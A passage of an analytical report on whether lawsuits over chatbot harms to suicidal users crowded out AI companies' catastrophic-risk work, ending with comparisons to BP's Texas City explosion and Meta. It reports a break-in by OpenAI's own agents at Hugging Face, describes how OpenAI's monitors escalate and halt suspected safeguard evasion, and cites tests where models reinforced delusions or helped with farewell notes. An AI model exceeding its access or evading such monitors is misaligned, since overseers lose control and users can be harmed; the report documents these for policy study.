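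OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model to follow them, and measured improvement by counting how often it still failed to. The automated scores therefore show mainly that the model learned OpenAI's rules. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the replies improved, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies in real use that were bad before or after the update, so we can't tell how many bad replies to suicidal users remain after a 65% drop. On the hard test cases about suicide, 9% of the new model's replies still broke the rules, but OpenAI had chosen those cases because models tend to fail them.

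The figures OpenAI published in May 2026 have a similar gap because they don't include the starting rates. OpenAI said its latest changes had improved "safe-response performance" by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming others. The 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### Independent tests

Outside testers agree that newer models handle obvious crises better. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model versions from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 invented users, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 kinds of behaviour that clinicians had helped define. Older models such as GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or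 mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and they almost never encouraged or assisted suicide.

Recent models responded less well when a user presented the danger as a practical or creative task. They would still help with a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was describing their own plans, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Transluce relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for information about real users, but it released its transcripts so that others could check the results. It could test the oldest models only through the version sold to software developers, which may have behaved differently from the consumer app.

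Tests of products aimed at teenagers have gone worse. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, judged that ChatGPT for Teens posed an "unacceptable risk". Its AI director, Robbie Torney, said the product did not act very differently from the previous version in warning parents, avoiding the role of a friend or helping with learning (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Chakarian (2026) also reported on the failed alerts in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. A year earlier, OpenAI had consulted Common Sense Media on its parental controls, and Torney had called them "a good starting point".

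The two sets of results are compatible. Companies seem to have improved how their models reply in a crisis more than they have improved the systems around the models, such as alerts and age-specific rules. Transluce similarly found that models were generally no safer in the companies' consumer apps than in the versions for developers, apart from the apps' banners pointing to sources of help.

### What the work has cost

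No company has published a budget for any of these measures. The most detailed public numbers concern OpenAI's outside clinicians. OpenAI was working with more than 90 physicians in August 2025. By October it had a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had recently helped with its research. They wrote model answers, advised on policy and reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's replies. OpenAI has not disclosed their hours or pay. If each review took half an hour, the reviews would have taken about 900 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. Clinical work on this scale is a small expense for OpenAI. OpenAI also has a council of outside experts on well-being, and in December 2025 it offered up to $2 million in research grants on AI and mental health.

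OpenAI has not disclosed the information most relevant to whether this work drew effort away from catastrophic risks: how many engineers built the classifiers, age model and safety summaries, what they would otherwise have worked on, and how much computing power the systems use. It describes its reviewers only as a small, specially trained team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* calls those who read ChatGPT messages a "tiny group" that cannot keep up. Until 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of suicide. The company has not said whether it hired people for the new search or reassigned existing investigators.

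### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The order of events helps to separate the suits from other causes.

| Date | Outside pressure | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2025 | Users send executives strange conversations; many complain of flattery | OpenAI works on sycophancy tests and protections for vulnerable users |
| August 2025 | Press reports on Meta; Raine suit on the 26th; warning from 44 attorneys general | OpenAI releases GPT-5 before the suit, then promises parental controls; Meta announces limits |
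| September 2025 | Letter from California and Delaware; federal inquiry into seven companies | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI updates GPT-5; Character.AI announces its ban |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI introduces age prediction |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact and describes safety summaries |
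| June 2026 | Several states subpoena OpenAI; Florida sues | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI began to improve its models' replies before the Raines sued. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that executives knew of disturbing conversations by March 2025, and that the head of safety systems told colleagues in June what his team was doing for vulnerable users. GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions more, came out in August. Garcia's suit against Character.AI was already public and may have influenced OpenAI, but the suits against OpenAI did not displace any other safety work those engineers gave up before 26 August 2025, when the Raines sued.

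Parental controls are more likely to be an effect of the litigation. The Raines asked for them in court, OpenAI promised them the same day, and they arrived five weeks later. OpenAI had planned to write about users in distress after its next major update, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to do so sooner. The suit therefore probably affected at least the timing. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have built the controls anyway, since five weeks is a short time to design such a system from nothing.

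Regulators were pressing for the same things, partly because of the suits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware cited Adam Raine's death when they warned OpenAI in September 2025, and the company consulted both on the parental controls. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both the Raine and Garcia cases, told Nolan that the suits were partly meant to create regulatory pressure. The measures that followed a regulator's letter were therefore not all independent of the litigation.

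Other measures have strong explanations besides the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced age prediction as it prepared to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), and a company that wants to sell erotica to adults needs to know which users are minors. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), and ChatGPT for Teens came after that subpoena. Meta made its changes after bad press.

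The history of break reminders suggests that outside pressure matters even when staff already have the idea. OpenAI's researchers proposed the reminders after a study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an account republished by the MIT Media Lab, some colleagues thought the study too small, and the company dropped the suggestion until reports emerged of severe harm to users. But the reminders were in place by the day the Raines sued, so publicity was enough to bring them about.

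OpenAI says little about the suits' influence. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation", though a defendant has reasons not to credit the people suing it. Litigation also did not override commercial aims. In October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

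The suits probably sped up parental controls and alerts but had less effect on the retraining of models. If so, they caused only part of OpenAI's work on new protections, which limits how much other work they could have displaced.

### The objection that liability makes chatbots defensive

Some critics argue that liability makes chatbots worse for the people it is meant to protect. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* presents a version of this argument by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. They argue that a company can't predict which conversations will end in a death. Even clinicians often can't, and roughly one in two patients who take their own lives had told a doctor, weeks or months earlier, that they were not considering it. A company that fears being sued over any conversation will choose the reply that is easiest to defend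 in court, which may mean giving a crisis line number at the first mention of sadness or ending the conversation.

Such replies can do harm. A person who already knows about the crisis line may feel dismissed or ashamed, and some established methods of suicide prevention build trust before offering a referral. Many people turn to chatbots because they can't afford a therapist or don't want to see one. In a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion app, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. These self-reports don't establish how many would otherwise have died. Miers and Yeh propose a liability shield for companies that offer thoughtful mental health support, modelled on the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post.

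ITIF also warns that a vague duty to prevent harm could lead companies to block useful discussion of suicide and eating disorders. But it supports narrower rules, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. A company can meet that requirement without ending the conversation.

A reader commenting on the Techdirt article replied that a physical product that occasionally talked people into suicide would be taken off the shelves, however useful others found it. That supports holding companies responsible, but it doesn't answer the prediction about how they will behave. The evidence on their behaviour is mixed. In October 2025, a Stanford psychiatrist compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 gave advice suited to a user's particular symptoms instead of a generic referral to a hotline. However, most of that improvement may predate the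 Raine suit. Transluce's results cover models released up to July 2026, when OpenAI faced many suits. Those models still discussed suicide in fiction, sometimes too readily. They also connected users to human support more often, which could reflect better judgement or more automatic referrals.

Hotline messages have not kept OpenAI out of court either. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine many times to seek help, but his family sued over what else it told him. If juries agree with them, companies would have to improve the whole conversation to protect themselves. Ending conversations is a more tempting defence. A family can show a court the messages in which a chatbot discussed a noose, but if a chatbot cuts someone off and that person later dies, the record contains little to blame it for. Courts could therefore punish harmful engagement far more often than harmful refusal. A legal shield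 for thoughtful support would reduce that imbalance, but judges would still have to decide which support qualified, and families would bear the loss when a protected company got it wrong.

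## Has work on catastrophic risk shrunk because of the suits?

No public evidence shows that the suits have reduced catastrophic-risk work at any AI company. OpenAI, their main target, has dissolved or reorganised several safety teams since 2024. But these changes began before any family sued the company, and competition and a planned share sale could explain the later ones. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its most powerful model because of what the model might do in a cyberattack.

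### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a company's own records of the people and computing power it assigned to each type of risk before and after the suits, but no leading AI company publishes them. Outsiders rely on former employees' occasional counts of staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. By that August, about 16 remained.

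Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much work gets done. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). If agents can do much of a safety team's work, the team's computing power may matter more than its size.

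OpenAI has given two 20% figures for computing power that are easy to confuse. In 2023 it promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In August 2026 it estimated that a new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The second figure covers only part of the company's work, so it doesn't show what share of the total goes to safety. The states' suits cite a pledge like the one from 2023 and may eventually make better figures public.

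Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use computing power and let an independent auditor check the numbers. In their made-up example, a company spends 64% on making models more capable, 4% on safeguard classifiers and 4% on other research, including safety. Such disclosures would be a large improvement, but they would need finer categories to show whether work on consumer harms is displacing work on catastrophic risks, because a classifier that detects suicidal users and one that detects requests about nerve agents would both count as safeguards.

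Research papers are public and easy to count, but companies can withhold their findings. Companies also publish many of their safety tests in system cards. These show that a company tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, but not how long staff spent on the test or what they left out. Delays become public mainly when a company announces them. If managers shorten a test to meet a launch date, outsiders may never find out.

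### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI made its 20% pledge when it announced the Superalignment team, which it set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also had an AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. It broke up that team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Garcia sued Character.AI that same month, and the Raines sued OpenAI ten months later.

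OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, though some accounts call it the successor to Superalignment. Its seven employees all moved to other teams. Disbanding it may therefore have removed little technical work on misuse or loss of control.

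In between, OpenAI advertised a job that covered both kinds of safety work. In December 2025 it offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would be in charge of assessing catastrophic risks from its models. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that Altman, in his post about the job, mentioned reducing harms to both users' mental health and cybersecurity.

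OpenAI's job advertisement is the clearest public sign that it expected one executive to deal with both consumer harm and catastrophic risk. But Altman asked for people interested in cyberattacks, biological capabilities and systems that improve themselves. He also mentioned mental health, perhaps because it was in the news. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and nobody has published how he divided his time between the two.

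OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The safety teams began to report to Mia Glaese, whose new post covered both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development", so that safety staff could influence decisions earlier. Critics argued that a safety team finds it harder to delay a product when it reports to the head of research.

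Heidecke's department had handled both tests for dangerous capabilities and protections for vulnerable users. If consumer-protection work displaced catastrophic-risk work anywhere at OpenAI, this was a likely place, because one manager could move engineers between the two. But no former employee has publicly described such a move, and the reorganisation affected both kinds of work.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

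Both accounts say senior people are in charge of separate risks, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro moved to work on AI that improves itself, a central concern in research on loss of control. The dispute is about whether a single team still looks at all the risks together. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to object to their own team's launch.

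Breaking up a central team would not by itself end OpenAI's formal process for judging a model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Top executives accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. But the group needs people to run the tests and write the assessments, and OpenAI hasn't published how many people did this work before or after July.

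### The slowdown of August 2026

A few days after the reported break-up, OpenAI applied its framework more strictly than it ever had. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated every earlier model at least one level lower. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for a critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

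OpenAI was already responding to a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Engineers isolated risky work from the internet and tightened access to shared services, which OpenAI says caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

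The new monitoring system is catastrophic-risk work. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

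During the slowdown, OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from Astra-class models to other models. In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI has not said how much of the computing power went to safety research, but it did give safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

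According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated critical for cyber risk, on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The delay was arguably short, but OpenAI accepted it at a time of intense competition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down itself.

At least one senior executive was also paying attention to loss of control. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay calling for "extreme caution". He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's three main goals includes building an automated AI researcher and using it to work on alignment, and he called that goal "by far the most urgent". Publishing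 an essay takes little effort, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that the suits had pushed such risks off the executives' agenda.

OpenAI admits that before the break-in it did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Without the suits, it might have expanded the monitoring sooner, if the engineers who could have done that work were assigned to age prediction instead. Nobody has produced evidence that they were, and the company could equally have limited the monitoring to save money or to keep its research moving quickly.

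### Explanations other than the suits

The earliest losses came before the suits, so the suits could not have caused them. When Kokotajlo counted 16 people where there had been about 30, no family had sued any AI company over a user's death. OpenAI had already ended Superalignment by then, and it ended AGI Readiness before any family sued OpenAI itself. Since it dissolved both safety teams before facing such a suit, it might well have dissolved others later even if no family had sued.

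Disputes inside OpenAI explain part of the early decline. Leike left after concluding that products had taken priority over safety, and Kokotajlo described people "sort of individually giving up" as the company became more commercial. After a team's leaders leave, the remaining staff have more reason to go and managers have more reason to merge the team with another.

By 2026 OpenAI was also preparing to go public, at a possible valuation of about $1 trillion. Altman told staff to give up "side quests" and focus on the main business, and the company closed Sora, its video app. Leaders outside safety were leaving too. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left that year, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) discussed the head of ethics and the head of safety systems alongside the head of revenue. If people were leaving every part of the company, the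 loss of some safety leaders doesn't need a separate explanation.

Competition gave OpenAI another reason to economise. The Financial Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, behind an estimated $47 billion at Anthropic. A company that fears losing users to competitors may both cut the time for testing new models and make its chatbot more engaging, which can lead to more suits. Suits and weaker catastrophic-risk work would then appear together without one causing the other.

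The suits may have indirectly encouraged the July reorganisation. A company that faces a subpoena from 42 state attorneys general as it prepares to sell shares has good reason to show investors a clear chain of responsibility for safety. But the reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean that the company does less work on catastrophic risk.

### Heavily and lightly sued companies

If the suits pulled effort away from catastrophic risk, companies that face many suits should have done worse on that risk than similar companies that face few. OpenAI is the obvious example of a heavily sued company, and Anthropic is probably the best comparison. Both develop some of the most capable models and have published safety frameworks.

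The *AI Safety Index* is the best-known public measure that covers both. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, has published it since 2024. The grades below come from the Summer 2026 edition, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The risk assessment area includes tests for dangerous capabilities, and the existential safety area covers preparations for keeping control of very advanced AI.

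| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | C |
| Meta | D− | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C− | F | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI matched Anthropic on existential safety and did slightly better on risk assessment, where the reviewers credited its wider range of tests and its use of outside testers. It did worse on current harms. A large shift of effort from catastrophic risk to consumer protection should have produced roughly the opposite pattern.

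A comparison of two companies can't support much more than that, and these two differed long before the suits. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety. Anthropic's early ban on minors probably spared it some suits, so the number of suits partly reflects choices that also affect other safety work. The suits against OpenAI also influence Anthropic, because its lawyers can read the complaints and its managers may change their plans to avoid being sued.

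OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, while Anthropic's stayed at C+. But the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also fell, and none of them has been a main target of families' lawsuits.

The companies' promises to pause are more informative. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to stop development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Some made the commitment depend on what competitors do. Anthropic retreated as well as OpenAI, so heavy consumer litigation is unlikely to be the main cause. Competition affects all four companies and better fits the reasons some of them gave.

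### Do companies that do well on one harm do well on the other?

In the Summer 2026 grades, companies that do better on current harms generally also do better on existential safety. The same three companies have the best grades for both. When the letter grades are converted to numbers on the Index's scale, the correlation between the two sets is about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do moderately well on current harms but fail on existential safety, and no company has the reverse pattern.

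The correlation is fragile because it rests on nine companies, six of which have the same grade, an F. It may also reflect how much information the reviewers could find about each company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and those four have the lowest overall scores. Mistral objected that the Index penalises open models, whose business customers can add their own safety controls. Several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, which might make them grade existential safety more strictly than other areas.

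Even if the correlation were reliable, the suits could still be displacing work on catastrophic risk. A rich company can do more work on both catastrophic risk and consumer harm than a poor one, and still move staff from the first to the second when families sue. Good managers may also improve everything a company does. The correlation does cast doubt on the idea that companies must generally choose between the two, because the leading companies do comparatively well on both.

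Changes over time would be a better test, but the editions aren't directly comparable. The institute graded six companies in 2024, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, so a change in a reviewer's priorities can change a grade. In 2026 the reviewers also counted the companies' growing military work as a current harm, though it is unrelated to protecting chatbot users.

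Those warnings apply to the December 2025 edition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that its scores for current harms had dropped considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. The reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". They also found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling AI smarter than people. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, noted that few grades in any area rose above a C. The reviewers therefore already considered catastrophic-risk work weak when most of the suits were only weeks old.

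The Summer 2026 reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June, so their grades don't reflect the July reorganisation, the break-in at Hugging Face or the August slowdown.

### The complaint that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Some critics think the focus on catastrophic risk has pulled effort away from existing harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. On this account, the suits would be correcting a long-standing imbalance.

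The Index gives limited support to her criticism of Anthropic. The company's B− for current harms was the highest of the nine companies' grades, though it still leaves plenty to criticise. Its D+ for existential safety doesn't show that it neglects catastrophic risk more than present harm, because the reviewers asked for different things in the two areas. Companies can use known methods to reduce bad advice to users, but nobody has yet shown how to control an AI system much more capable than people.

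The best data on the industry's earlier priorities come from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research was increasingly about alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of all papers by the companies dealt with risks that arise in use, such as bad medical information, persuasion, misinformation or false answers.

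The gap was widest on the subjects of the later suits. After adjusting for papers with authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues found six company papers on what they called behavioural risks, including sycophancy and persuasion. None covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole database examined the moderation and filtering systems in companies' products.

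Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief that very unlikely catastrophes deserve special attention. We can't tell from their numbers how much each contributes. A company that sells chatbots has an obvious reason not to publish research on whether they are addictive, even if nobody there worries about human extinction. But the universities, which don't sell chatbots, devoted only 6% of their papers to the neglected risks, slightly more than the companies did.

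The study also counts only publications, and a company can train a model to withhold self-harm instructions without publishing a paper about it. The researchers found risk topics by searching titles and abstracts for certain words, so they may have missed relevant papers. "Alignment" is a broad label that includes teaching a model to follow instructions, which makes the product more useful as well as safer, so a large number of alignment papers doesn't prove that companies were devoted to preventing catastrophe.

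The data end five months before the Raine suit, so they can't show what the suits changed, but they do give a baseline. Strauss and colleagues treat early cases, such as the one against Character.AI, as a useful guide to what safety researchers should study next. Following that advice would have taken little effort away from other safety research. The companies published roughly 240 safety papers, after adjusting for shared authorship. If they had tripled their six behavioural papers to 18 and taken all the extra effort from other safety research, that research would have shrunk by about 5%. Building and running protections for hundreds of millions of users would take more effort than the papers, but a count of papers leaves that work out.

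## What happened when other industries were pressed on visible harms?

Oil refining, social media and medicine have all faced pressure over harms that outsiders could see or count. At a BP refinery, managers and regulators tracked minor injuries while the danger of an explosion grew. Former Meta researchers say lawyers stopped them from studying harm to children because the findings could have hurt the company in court. Military hospitals spent slightly more on patients who could sue than on those who couldn't. None of these cases closely resembles a suit against a chatbot company, and only the medical one has a good estimate of what would have happened without the pressure.

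### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, filled a distillation tower with flammable liquid and left its drain valve closed for more than three hours. The liquid, normally about six and a half feet deep, reached 158 feet, while a faulty gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. Liquid then shot out of a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990.

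Refineries distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, overfilled vessels and other failures that can cause fires, explosions or toxic releases. For example, a handrail improves personal safety, while a working alarm on a distillation tower improves process safety.

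After the explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. The panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety and significantly improved it, but had not emphasised process safety. BP had also mistakenly taken its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

The injury rate at Texas City was especially misleading. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report*, it was a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there the year before. Personal safety numbers were the only safety measures in BP's incentive programmes, managers' contracts and plant goals. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen beyond the range of the gauge. Operators didn't report it, and managers didn't look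 at the computer records that would have shown it. The refinery investigated only two of eight earlier releases from the same vent system as safety incidents. A manager whose bonus depended on the injury rate lost nothing by overlooking such warnings, much as the multitask model predicts.

Government inspectors had the same bias. In the 1990s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, began collecting injury data from individual sites and using it to choose where to inspect. In the 20 years before the explosion, it carried out one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. Between 1995 and March 2005, it carried out only nine comprehensive planned process safety inspections among roughly 2,800 facilities in high-hazard industries, and none at a refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that OSHA's focus on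 sites with high injury rates, "while important", had reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes.

After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA noted in its report that the petrochemical industry had fewer ordinary accidents than the rest of manufacturing. It promised to change its priorities to reflect the risk of catastrophe. Fifteen years later it still relied heavily on injury rates, perhaps because they were easy to collect, while a full process safety inspection could take a trained team weeks or months.

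Misleading numbers were only part of the cause. BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25% in 1999 and challenged them to cut another 25% for 2005. Executives had received warnings about the refinery's condition from BP's own audits since 2002, and the site's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". At least some managers therefore knew that the low injury rate didn't make the refinery safe. Better indicators would have made the danger harder to ignore, but the refinery would still have needed money for repairs.

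The Baker Panel came closest to describing displacement when it criticised "initiative overload". BP's head office had sent the refineries so many well-meant programmes that staff struggled to keep up, and the panel thought this might have weakened process safety. The panel did not estimate how many hours the programmes took or say how many of them concerned personal safety. It also lacked the information to decide whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety work.

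BP focused on minor injuries at Texas City mainly because of how it measured safety. Neither the Baker Panel nor the Chemical Safety Board blamed lawsuits for this focus. The case therefore supports the idea that organisations neglect rare disasters when they reward progress on common accidents, but it doesn't show that litigation has the same effect. Lawsuits could have that effect if they led executives to judge safety by one set of numbers. An AI company would repeat BP's mistake if its board saw fewer bad replies to suicidal users and concluded that its models were also unlikely to help with a cyberattack.

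### Separate measures for process safety

The Chemical Safety Board wanted the industry to measure process safety directly, using both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as leaks. Leading indicators, such as the share of equipment inspections finished on time, track whether protections are in place.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard for process safety indicators in April 2010. The first two of its four tiers count releases of hazardous material and are suitable for nationwide public reporting. The other two help individual plants spot weaknesses before a release. BP began to track fires, explosions, gas releases and overdue inspections, and appointed directors to oversee process safety. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million and said it would inspect more than 100 refineries in 2007, according to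 EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report*.

The evidence that companies adopted the indicators is much stronger than the evidence that the indicators prevented accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* records that the board has closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, but it doesn't compare accident rates before and after. OSHA still hasn't acted on the remaining recommendation, which was to require companies to review the safety effects of reorganisations, staff cuts and budget cuts. BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster began in the same month that the petroleum institute published its standard, which was too early to test the standard but three years after the Baker Panel's warnings. In 2022 a fire killed two workers at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after liquid again overflowed from a vessel. These disasters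 don't prove that the indicators failed, because there might have been more without them.

People who work in process safety generally don't think it competes with personal safety. For *The impact of the BP baker report* (2011), Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Of the 331 who had read at least some of the Baker Panel's report, 254 said the two kinds of safety improve together or depend on each other, 39 said they were unrelated, and only 3 said improving one meant sacrificing some of the other. This is modest evidence that work on one kind of safety helps the other, since careful maintenance and honest reporting help with both. But only 384 of the 5,106 people invited took part, and they gave general opinions rather than describing how their employers divided a budget. And BP had improved its personal safety while its process safety at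 Texas City got worse.

The leading AI developers have one advantage over BP because they already test for dangerous capabilities separately from how their chatbots treat distressed users. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 showed that such a test can lead to expensive action. But refiners can learn from a long history of fires, and engineers knew how to prevent the one at Texas City. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes that could show whether an indicator predicts them.

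### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers to study how its products affected people, including teenagers. In autumn 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, told Congress that the company's products were contributing to mental health problems among teenagers. Two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had responded by restricting research.

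Jason Sattizahn, who studied safety in Meta's virtual reality products, said that researchers on sensitive subjects had to show their plans, data and reports to a company lawyer for approval at every stage (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). In one study, 47% of women and 23% of men said that harm they experienced in these products had caused anxiety or stress. He testified that Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also said that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them, and that it told him to erase evidence that adults had sought sex acts and nude photographs from children in Germany.

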